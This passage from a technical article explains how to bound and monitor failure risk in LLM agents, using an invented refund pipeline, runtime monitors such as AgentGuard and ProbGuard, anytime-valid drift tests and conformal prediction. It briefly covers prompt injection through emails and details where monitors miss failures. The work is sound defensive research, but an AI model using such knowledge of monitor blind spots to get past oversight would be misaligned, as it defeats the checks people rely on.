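In the refund pipeline, the agent that reads emails and receipts could be given no tools and allowed to pass on only an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Hidden instructions could then cause it to pass on false entries, but the instructions themselves could not reach the other agents. The rule that refunds go only to the original card also stops an attacker from redirecting another customer's refund. The attacker could still get an undeserved refund to their own card, because the pipeline must be able to pay refunds.

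The shop can make that remaining failure less likely by limiting k, the number of attempts. If code sends a customer to a clerk after three refused claims, an attack with an independent 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 3% chance per account, compared with about 63% over 100 attempts. The limit is less effective against a fraudster who can open many accounts.

When the failure is revealing dangerous information, the capability to remove is the model's knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the material, but they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

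## Estimating the risk while an agent runs

The bounds discussed so far describe the risk of a run before it starts and are the same for every request of a given type, although some runs get into trouble halfway through. If the refund agents have just found that the carrier's records contradict the customer, a wrong payment is probably now more likely, and the shop may still have time to prevent it. To do so, the shop needs a runtime monitor, which is software that watches a running system and can warn, block or stop it.

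Several recent monitors for agents follow roughly the same loop:

1. Record the trace, which is the sequence of the agent's states, actions and tool results.
2. Map each moment of the trace to one of a few abstract states, such as "the records conflict".
3. Count how often each state follows each other state.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities, which gives a Markov model of the agent's behaviour.
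5. Use a model checker, a program that calculates the properties of such models, to find the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
6. Compare that probability with an intervention threshold.
7. If the risk is too high, stop the run, warn the agent or call a person.

Developers can build the model before release from recorded runs, or keep updating it while the agent works.

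### From counts to a risk

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Suppose the invented refund pipeline has four states. In "work", the agents are handling a request and the records agree. In "risky", the records conflict. A run ends either in "done", a correct payment or refusal, or in "unsafe", a wrong payment. The shop's traces give these probabilities for the next step:

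| From | to work | to risky | to done | to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This pipeline is much worse than the one in the manager's claim, which keeps the numbers easy to follow. The query for the model checker is the probability of eventually reaching "unsafe". Call it w from "work" and r from "risky". Each is an average over the possible next steps:

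w = 0.1w + 0.2r

r = 0.6w + 0.1

The solution is w = 2.6% and r = 11.5%. The risk in the "risky" state is higher than the 10% chance of an immediate wrong payment because the agents may return to "work" and then run into another conflict.

For larger chains, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, uses the standard matrix formula N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Q holds the probabilities of moving between states in which the run continues, I is the identity matrix, and N holds the expected number of visits to each state. A refund run that starts in "work" visits "risky" 0.256 times on average, and each visit has a 10% chance of leading straight to a wrong payment, so the probability of a wrong payment is again 2.6%.

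A monitor that acts when the chance of staying safe is below 90% would act in "risky", where the chance is 88.5%, but not in "work", where it is 97.4%. About 22% of runs reach "risky" at some point, so at 1,000 requests a day the monitor would send 222 to a clerk to prevent about 26 wrong payments. If it stopped those runs instead, the share of runs that end correctly would fall from 97.4% to 77.8%.

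The query can be useless if it sets no limit on the number of steps. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of agents on simulated office and technical tasks and sorted each step into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". In their chain, the probability of eventually reaching "violated" is 100% from every level, because the chain has no state for a finished task and a modelled agent keeps working until something goes wrong. They therefore calculate the risk over the next five steps. A step limit also suits the question Koohestani used to introduce Dynamic Probabilistic Assurance, which was about a fixed budget.

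### Adding the agent's choices

A Markov chain treats the agent's choice of action as a random event. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates the choice from its outcome and gives the probability of each next state for each action. Because an MDP does not specify how the agent chooses, the probability of reaching "unsafe" ranges from Pmin, if the agent makes the safest possible choices, to Pmax, if it makes the most dangerous ones.

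Suppose that when the records conflict, the refund agents can either ask a clerk, which always takes them back to "work", or decide at once, which leads to a wrong payment 25% of the time. If they ask in 60% of cases, the result is the chain above, with a risk of 11.5% from "risky". That risk would be zero if they always asked and 25% if they always decided at once.

A monitor for wrong payments should therefore use either Pmax or the actual frequencies of the agents' choices. A warning tied to Pmin would never go off in this example, however recklessly the agents behaved.

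### AgentGuard

Koohestani's prototype, AgentGuard, models an agent as an MDP and has four components:

- The trace monitor and event abstractor records the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and converts them into transitions between states.
- The online model learner updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
- The probabilistic model checker, an existing program called Storm, recalculates the chosen properties.
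- The dashboard and actuator shows the results to a person and can trigger alerts or automatic responses.

Developers list the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and insert a function call in the agent's code to log each transition. The analysis runs in a separate thread alongside the agent.

Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, the bug-fixing agent mentioned earlier. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are calls to its 14 tools. In this example, AgentGuard learns that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The model checker then calculates the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. If even the minimum is very high, the agent is probably in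 a loop, and the software could end the run before it exceeds its budget.

Both of these figures describe the best case. A low maximum probability of success is a good reason to stop, because no choice of tools seen so far is likely to help. A high maximum is weak evidence that the run is going well, because the agent may not make the choices that lead to success.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper reports no measured benefit. Some machine-written summaries give figures for savings from using it, but these are not in the paper. Koohestani also points out that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for complex agents.

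### Learning the states from traces

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, January 2026) describes software intended to spare developers from defining the states by hand. The software records selected variables at every tool call and learns a decision tree from them. The tree branches on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet, and each leaf becomes a state. The software picks the questions that most reduce its uncertainty about which tool the agent will use next.

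The next tool is convenient to predict because every trace records it, so no labelling is needed. But states that predict the next tool well may predict failure badly. Suppose the refund agents call the payment tool both when they have confirmed that a parcel is lost and when they have only assumed it. Separating these two situations would not improve the tree's predictions of the next tool, so the tree can group them together even though the second is much more dangerous.

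The method's name refers to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a remedy for states that are too broad. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes the general idea. The analysis starts with a coarse model. When the model checker finds a way to violate the property, the software checks whether the real system could behave that way. If it could not, a state in the model combines situations that differ, and the software splits that state. Koohestani and colleagues have designed such a step for agents but have not yet implemented it.

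Their prototype again uses Storm, this time to compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. The team suggests warning when the latter exceeds a threshold, but this has the weakness shown above for Pmin. The prototype also calculates how probable the run so far is under the learned model and flags it if it is much less probable than earlier runs of the same length. This can catch strange behaviour that nobody has defined as a failure, but it may also flag harmless runs and miss a wrong payment that looks routine.

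The only test used a toy agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 that contained deliberate anomalies. The prototype detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms about the ratio. The team attributes the false alarms to states that cover too many different patterns.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort an agent's actions and their results into categories. An algorithm then arranges the categorised runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways into single states. Two points in the same category can therefore become different states if what follows them differs, so the resulting model can take some of the history into account. The paper uses such models to explain agents' strategies and does not test them as monitors.

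### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* has more experimental evidence behind it than either of Koohestani's prototypes. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) tested it on household agents and a self-driving car, both in simulation. Experts describe each state by a set of yes-or-no facts. For a household agent that must not leave a hot stove unattended, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the agent has been away too long. They also rule out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

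ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times j followed i, nᵢ is the number of recorded transitions out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can possibly follow it. Adding 1 to each count is called Laplace smoothing. It prevents the model from treating a transition as impossible just because no trace happened to contain it.

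When data are scarce, smoothing can determine the estimate. In 30 runs, the refund pipeline would visit "risky" about eight times. If none of those visits led directly to a wrong payment, plain counting would give a probability of zero, and smoothing would give 1/(8 + 3), or 9%. This estimate is close to the 10% in the example, but the same eight visits would also give 9% if the true probability were 1 in 10,000.

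### How many traces a guarantee takes

Wang and colleagues also state how much data would be enough for a guarantee. They want the estimated probability of staying safe to be within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. It is sufficient if the number of visits to each state i satisfies

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²]

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest gap between 1/2 and the observed frequency of any transition out of state i. B, the conditioning number, measures how much small errors in individual transitions can add up in the final probability. With four states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each state requires at most 307 visits if B is 1 and at most about 30,700 if B is 10.

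For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee would require between 530 and 100,000 traces. For the car, B was between 10 million and 100 million because the car rarely changes state. The team therefore dropped smoothing for the car and used a narrower guarantee, which covers only the property the monitor checks and requires 185 to 1,016 traces.

The ProbGuard experiments used 30 traces per scenario. The paper acknowledges that this is too few for certification and says the aim was to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. The results below are therefore evidence about ProbGuard's usefulness, but the guarantee does not apply to the models that produced them.

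Even with enough traces, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated probability of staying safe is 86% and the monitor's threshold is 90%. The true value could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, so the guarantee would not show whether the agent met the threshold. The refund shop cares about risks of around 0.1%, but lowering ε to 0.001 would require roughly 10,000 times as many visits.

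### Safety and task completion

The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. ProbGuard either stopped a run when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue. The last column here is calculated from the other two:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks | Unsafe outcomes per 100 completed tasks |
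|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Stop below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

The strictest monitor cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but also cut completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. It seems to have stopped about 87% of all runs. Judging by the unmonitored results, about 44% of the runs it stopped would have ended unsafely, only slightly more than the 41% among all runs. Much of the safety improvement therefore came from letting the agent do very little. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% roughly halved both unsafe outcomes and completed tasks, so the ratio between them barely changed.

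Warning the agent was a much better compromise. The warning names the safety rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. With it, the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor, and its ratio of unsafe outcomes to completed tasks was not much higher than under the strictest stopping rule. But 14% of runs still ended unsafely, because the agent can ignore or misunderstand the warning. That rate may be acceptable if people can undo the mistakes. For payments, the shop would do better to pass the request to a clerk.

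For stopping an agent to prevent harm, the monitor must also be able to block the harmful action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives three conditions for this: every action with an effect must pass through a checkpoint, the check must come before the action takes effect, and the software must not carry out a refused action. The refund pipeline can meet these conditions if the code that moves the money waits for the monitor's decision. A monitor that reads the logs even a second later can report the loss but can't prevent it.

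### Early warnings and false alarms

For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic but contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, they measured how long before the violation ProbGuard first raised an alarm. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

| Required probability of staying safe | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe drives |
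|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The warning of 38.66 seconds comes from a setting that also flagged every safe drive, so it is not evidence that the monitor can predict violations. The results at 30% are more meaningful because the monitor caught every violation without a false alarm. But in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second of warning, and the shortest warning lasted less than the tenth of a second the calculation took.

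ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and does not update it afterwards, which makes the model easier to test but leaves it outdated if the agent's behaviour changes. AgentGuard keeps learning, so it can follow such changes, but interventions limit the data it can learn from. If the shop stops every refund run that enters the "risky" state, it no longer learns how many of those runs would have ended in a wrong payment. To keep that estimate current, the shop would have to let some of them continue against a copy of the payment system.

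### History that the states leave out

The sample bound limits the error from having too few traces. It assumes that the states are right and that the agent's history does not matter beyond its present state. Wang and colleagues name this assumption as a main threat to their results and say that the guarantee does not cover an inadequate choice of states.

A single state in a model can cover situations with very different risks. Suppose that in the invented chain, the first time the records conflict, the next step is a wrong payment in 6% of cases. If they conflict again later in the same run, it is a wrong payment in 36% of cases, perhaps because the agents have already tried the easy ways to resolve a conflict. The chance of returning to "work" is 60% either way. About 87% of visits to "risky" are first visits, so the average chance of a wrong payment is still 10%, and the shop would learn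 the same chain as before.

That chain still gives the correct risk for a new run, 2.6%, and for a first conflict, 11.5%. It also gives 11.5% for a second conflict, but the true risk is 42%. A monitor that required only 80% safety would never act, even at a second conflict. More traces would only make the misleading average more precise.

The shop could solve this by using separate states for first and later conflicts, if it knew that the difference mattered. But 30 traces would contain only about one repeated conflict, far too few to estimate a probability. Splitting broad states into narrower ones reveals differences in risk but leaves too little data for each state.

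According to Ferrando, a monitor has enough information to answer a question about a run exactly when any two histories it can't distinguish have the same correct answer. The plain version of "risky" violates this condition because a first and a second conflict look identical to the monitor but call for different decisions.

### Whether real agents fit the model

Dhodapkar and Pishori used their traces to test the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Knowing the current level let them predict the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test firmly rejected the assumption. Yet using the previous level as well did not improve the monitor. Both versions detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

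Combining different kinds of tasks in one chain distorted the risk estimates more. In the combined chain, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while one at the "critical" level had only a 29.5% chance. The order was reversed because "mild" states came disproportionately from tasks such as answering clients, in which every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, a higher level meant a higher risk. The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each of four task types.

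Most of the monitor's success may come from differences between types of task, with little added by tracking the agent's state. Among the 357 runs, 180 of the 186 violations (97%) occurred in communication and data-handling tasks. Flagging all such tasks before they began would have caught those 180 violations and flagged 12% of safe runs, about the same rates as the monitor. The labels are also rough, because sending an email after reading sensitive data could count as a violation even if the agent had removed the data first.

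The choice of states matters for ProbGuard too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reproduced ProbGuard's method on traces from SWE-agent, a programming agent, using the agent's current activity as the state and no expert-written facts. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, this version gave the failed run the higher risk score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method reached 80%. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it left out the expert knowledge ProbGuard relies on. But many teams would lack that knowledge too, and without it, most states in the reproduction had too few visits for reliable estimates.

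### Checking the model and allowing for error

Developers can test a chain before relying on it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines two checks. One compares how long successful runs take with the chain's prediction. The other measures whether adding the previous state improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model. On 15 sets of simulated traces in which the previous state mattered, the previous-state check rejected the simple chain every time, but the duration check never did. Together, the checks accepted the chain on all 30 sets generated by a true Markov chain. The paper does not yet include tests on raw traces from the usual agent benchmarks. Checking only one step back would also miss some of the dependence in the refund example, where the earlier conflict may have occurred several steps before.

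A monitor can allow for scarce data by using a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest risk that any model within those ranges allows. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than that of the best possible monitor with the same observations.

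In the refund example, suppose the 10% chance of an immediate wrong payment comes from 3 cases in 30 visits to "risky". The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 24% for that chance. If the extra wrong payments replace correct endings, the risk rises from 11.5% to 28% in "risky" and from 2.6% to 6% in "work". The monitor still acts only in "risky", so the uncertainty does not change its decision in this example. The paper concerns autonomous machines such as aircraft, for which engineers can derive the possible states and transitions from physics. Its ranges do not account for a state missing from the model.

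### Acting on accumulated evidence

Other monitors avoid a model of states altogether. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, learn simple rules from past runs, such as "a tool call failed and the agent had made the same call before". At each step, their monitor updates a running score:

E = Π exp(λXₛ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(λ))

Xₛ is 1 if a rule applies at step s and 0 otherwise, p₀ is a reference rate based on how often the rules apply in runs that need no help, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. The monitor intervenes when E reaches 1/α, where α controls how readily it acts. Suppose p₀ is 10%, exp(λ) is 9 and α is 0.05. Each step at which a rule applies multiplies E by 5, and each other step multiplies it by 0.56. If a rule applies at both of the first two steps, E reaches 25, which is above the limit of 20.

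Chen and colleagues prove limits on both false alarms and missed failures, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs. They assume that future runs that need help resemble past runs that did, that the same holds for runs that don't need help, and that leaving out one past run would hardly change the monitor. They do not have to assume that the present state contains everything relevant.

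The method was tested on a programming agent that solved 18.33% of its tasks. The monitor reduced the text the model processed by 34.46%, but it also stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded. Among the runs it let finish, the success rate rose to 21.59%. These percentages would fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 32, including 3 that would have succeeded. If so, it missed about 70% of the failing runs. That is useful for a company that wants to spend less on hopeless attempts, but a shop that wants to prevent wrong payments would need to catch far more of the failures.

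## Detecting that a bound no longer holds

Runtime monitors and failure bounds both rely on evidence from earlier runs, which goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Suppose the refund shop made no wrong payments in its 3,000 test runs in spring and has quoted a bound of 0.1% ever since. Over the summer, it starts selling furniture, the carrier redesigns its tracking site, someone adds a sentence to the deciding agent's prompt, and the hosting company replaces the model. The shop has no evidence that the bound, which was correct for the spring pipeline, still holds for the autumn one.

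Engineers call such changes drift. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), drift in systems built on language models can arise in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy.

The probability of failure is p = Σ O(x) · q(x), where O(x) is the probability of receiving request x and q(x) is the probability of failing on it. New kinds of request change O(x), which the shop can see in the inputs before anything goes wrong. A new tool, prompt or model changes q(x) while the requests look the same as before.

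| Change in the invented pipeline | Where the shop can see it first | What only outcomes show |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about furniture | In the emails | Whether the agents handle them worse |
| Redesigned tracking site | In the tool results, if their format changes | Whether the agents misread them |
| Edited prompt | In the shop's own records | Its effect on decisions |
| Replaced model | In its answers to fixed test prompts | Its effect on decisions |
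| Fraudsters who write like honest customers | In outcomes | That they exist, and how often they succeed |

### Models that change without notice

A shop that rents its model may not be told when the provider replaces it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, every hour for over four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the team compared averages over successive windows of 24 samples.

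They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download them. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The count is uncertain because no provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through a large gateway returned the probabilities the method needs.

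Other methods need only ordinary answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 short answers to fixed prompts and compares them with an earlier set. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version, different serving software or reduced numerical precision at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in sampling randomness. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest of this kind. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter its answers noticeably.

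These methods can show that the model differs from the one the shop tested, but the shop has to count failures to find out whether the new one makes more mistakes.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The shop could keep calculating a confidence interval from live runs and raise an alarm when its lower limit is above 0.1%. But an ordinary 95% lower limit, like the upper bounds from test runs, is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Recalculating it after every run gives it many more chances to be wrong.

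Suppose the pipeline's failure rate is exactly 0.1%. One wrong payment within the first 51 runs pushes the lower limit above 0.1%, as do two within the first 355 or three within about the first 820. The probability of a false alarm is therefore about 11% within 1,000 runs and 14% within 2,000. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated checks raise false alarms when evaluating language models. According to Li, standard practice is to compare a recent average with a baseline after every new observation, using an ordinary significance test. On simulated streams in which nothing changed, this raised false alarms 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another. A test designed for continuous checking raised them 3% of the time.

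### A test the shop can check after every run

Such tests are called anytime-valid. For the refund pipeline, one could work as follows. The shop picks an alternative to the claimed failure rate, say 0.5% instead of 0.1%, and starts with evidence E = 1. After each run it multiplies E by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability under the claim:

- After a wrong payment, the factor is 0.005/0.001 = 5.
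- After a correct result, the factor is 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.

The alarm sounds when E reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% chance of a false alarm that the shop accepts.

If the claim is true, the average factor is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1. E then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with a dollar, plays only fair games and cannot borrow. By Ville's inequality, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Because this bound covers the whole future, the shop can check E as often as it likes.

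With three wrong payments in 500 runs, E is 5³ × (0.995/0.999)⁴⁹⁷, or about 17, so there is no alarm if the third one happened near the end. If it happened by run 459, E would have reached 20 and triggered the alarm. With four wrong payments, E is about 85 after 500 runs, and the alarm has already sounded. If the true rate is 0.5% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 900 runs on average, a little less than a day's requests.

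The choice of alternative affects which violations the test can detect. E tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 0.25%. At 0.2%, the claim is false, but E typically shrinks and the alarm may never sound. The shop can run several tests with different alternatives and use their average E, which has the same limit on false alarms.

A long good record also delays the alarm. After ten days at the claimed rate, E would typically be around 4 in 100 billion, and if the rate then rose to 0.5%, the alarm would take about another week. Starting a new test every Monday would prevent this, but each new test has its own chance of a false alarm, so the shop would need a higher threshold to keep the overall chance low.

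The runs do not have to be independent, as long as each one has at most a 0.1% probability of failing, whatever happened in the runs before it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this property to certify systems of several agents. In its simulation of 8,000 streams of 500 tasks, at most 4.71% of the streams gave a false alarm at any bet size tried, against a target of 5%. If a carrier's outage makes wrong payments cluster, however, the failure probability is above 0.1% during the outage, and the alarm may sound even though the long-run average is still within the claimed limit.

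*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to single runs. Another model scores each step an agent takes, and E compares how probable those scores are in failed and in successful runs. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. Because the probabilities are learned from past runs, a threshold of 1/α is no longer exact, so *E-valuator* sets the threshold using past successful runs. It needs at least 59 of them to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence.

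### Late and missing labels

To update E, the shop must know whether each payment was wrong. Customers who are underpaid complain within days, but those who are overpaid rarely do. Complaints therefore reveal only some of the wrong payments, and they may even become less frequent if the pipeline starts to overpay.

Having clerks check a random sample avoids this bias but delays the alarm. If they check 50 of each day's 1,000 runs, they need 18 days to check 900. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the pipeline would make about 90 wrong payments in that time, and another 35 if each verdict took a week.

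A language model can judge every run immediately, and a small number of human labels can correct for its average error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a model that answers questions. The error rate rose above its limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With human labels alone it came at about step 530, so the approach shortened the delay by roughly an eighth. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents similar monitors as a software library. Their guarantee requires enough human labels in each batch for the batch's estimate to be roughly normally distributed. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 200 labels would usually contain no wrong payments, so the method is better suited to common errors.

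The judge can drift too. If its scores fall, either the pipeline has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of human-labeled items and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. New requests cannot affect these items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge.

With 200 such items, and one rescored for every five new items, Li's monitor detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. When stricter instructions made the system look worse, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. But with only 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the system. A more lenient judge would be the greater danger for the refund shop because it would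 hide wrong payments.

A monitor that keeps learning from failed episodes can also stop flagging failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports simulations of robots whose monitor adjusts its alarm threshold during use. When the monitor adjusted the threshold after every episode, it flagged only 29% of failing episodes by their end, compared with 94% when it adjusted only after successes. Adjusting only after successes still produced false alarms in 19–37% of successful episodes under compound drift, when many failures came close together, compared with 8–9% otherwise.

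### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose the invented shop has a program that predicts how much refund a clerk would approve. The shop tests it on 99 past requests that weren't used to build it and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is $12, the shop uses a range of $12 either side of each new prediction. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old ones, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the clerk's answer. If the program then predicts $60 and the agents propose to pay $85, the payment is outside the range of $48 to $72, and the shop can ask a clerk.

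The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, although the ranges will then be wide. But the data must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 requests is equally probable. If the first 99 requests concerned clothes and the next one concerns a sofa, the data are not exchangeable. The 90% is also an average over requests. If 10% of emails have attachments, the ranges could be right for 45% of those emails and 95% of the rest.

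Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a related method to set alarm thresholds. A model scores the safety of a text as another model writes it, and the alarm sounds if the score falls below the threshold. To keep false alarms at or below ε on average, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] · r + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where r is the share of n safe calibration texts that set off the alarm. With 99 safe texts and ε = 10%, at most nine may do so.

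On math problems, this simple threshold caught wrong solutions after about half of the steps, much earlier than E-valuator, but E-valuator caught somewhat more of them. An anytime-valid version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one small model, presumably because it had learned the probabilities only approximately.

A monitor with a limit on false alarms can still miss failures. In tests, the monitors caught nearly all harmful text when the scoring model had been trained for that task, but less than 80% on another dataset when the scoring model was a general-purpose one.

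### How long until an unsafe output

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to estimate how many responses a model will give to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. The method gives each new prompt a lower bound on this number, and the bounds should be correct for 90% of prompts. For example, if each response has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the correct bound is 11, because the probability that the first ten responses are all safe is just over 90%.

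The difficulty is that most prompts produce no unsafe response within any number of samples that the testers can afford. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict, for each prompt, how many responses will come before the first unsafe one.
2. Choose which other prompts to test, and for how long, before seeing any of their responses. Each prompt has a known chance of selection, and prompts that were less likely to be selected count for more.
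3. Choose the highest set of limits for which the weighted share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%.

The team tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, which generated about 30 million responses to 99,442 sentence openings designed to provoke toxic completions. The method's limits were correct for close to 90% of test prompts and varied little when the team repeated the calibration. A simpler way of choosing which prompts to test gave invalid limits when the budget was small.

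The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it is 90% minus a margin. With the experiment's roughly 20,000 calibration prompts, the margin is at least 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and it grows if the testers spread their samples more thinly.

The guarantee requires prompts to be drawn independently from the same source as future prompts, though the responses to a prompt may depend on each other. A shift in what users ask could therefore invalidate the limits, as Davidov and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also does not cover a selected group of prompts, such as those with the highest limits. Because a classifier determined which responses counted as toxic, the limits describe the time until the classifier flags a response, which may differ from the time until a person would.

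### SafeML: measuring the distance from the training data

Since so many guarantees depend on new inputs resembling old ones, a system can check each input for resemblance before relying on it. A method called SafeML does this for classifiers. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, combine it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each variable. Their simulated example is a platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow one with a human driver. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and the system processes each reading as follows:

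1. Compare the colours of the sign's image with those of training images of the sign the network believes it has seen. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of values into the other.
2. Calculate a p-value, which is the share of random resamples that are at least as far from the training images.
3. Flag the reading as unreliable if the p-value for red, green or blue is 0.01 or less.
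4. Pass the flag and the predicted speed limit to the Bayesian network, along with the vehicle's speed, the distances between vehicles and the quality of the sensors.
5. Calculate the probabilities of six system states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle should switch to a simpler and more cautious form of cruise control.

The results below come from cases in which the distances and sensors gave no cause for concern:

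| Reading of the sign | Vehicle's speed | "Fully safe" | "Critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Within the predicted limit | 42.47% | 4.07% |
| Not flagged | Above the predicted limit | 10.19% | 3.97% |
| Flagged | Within the predicted limit | 2.42% | 54.08% |
| Flagged | Above the predicted limit | 3.02% | 42.49% |

Without SafeML, the system could assign the same 42.47% probability to "fully safe" whether it had read the sign correctly or not. A SafeML flag alone was enough to make "critical ML failure" the most probable state. The causal network is useful because it combines doubt about the sign with all the other information available to the vehicle.

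The evidence is limited to a handful of examples. The team lists eight flagged readings, two of which were correct, and acknowledges that SafeML occasionally misses errors. The team did not compare the 54.08% with how often flagged readings were wrong, so it is not a measured failure rate. It is also the same for every flagged image at a permitted speed, because the network receives only a yes-or-no flag, which does not distinguish a slightly unusual image from an extremely unusual one.

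The refund shop could compare new emails with its test emails in a similar way and notice the first furniture requests without waiting for labels. But the comparison would not detect an edited prompt, and it might raise alarms about harmless changes, such as Christmas greetings.

### NASA's safety indicators

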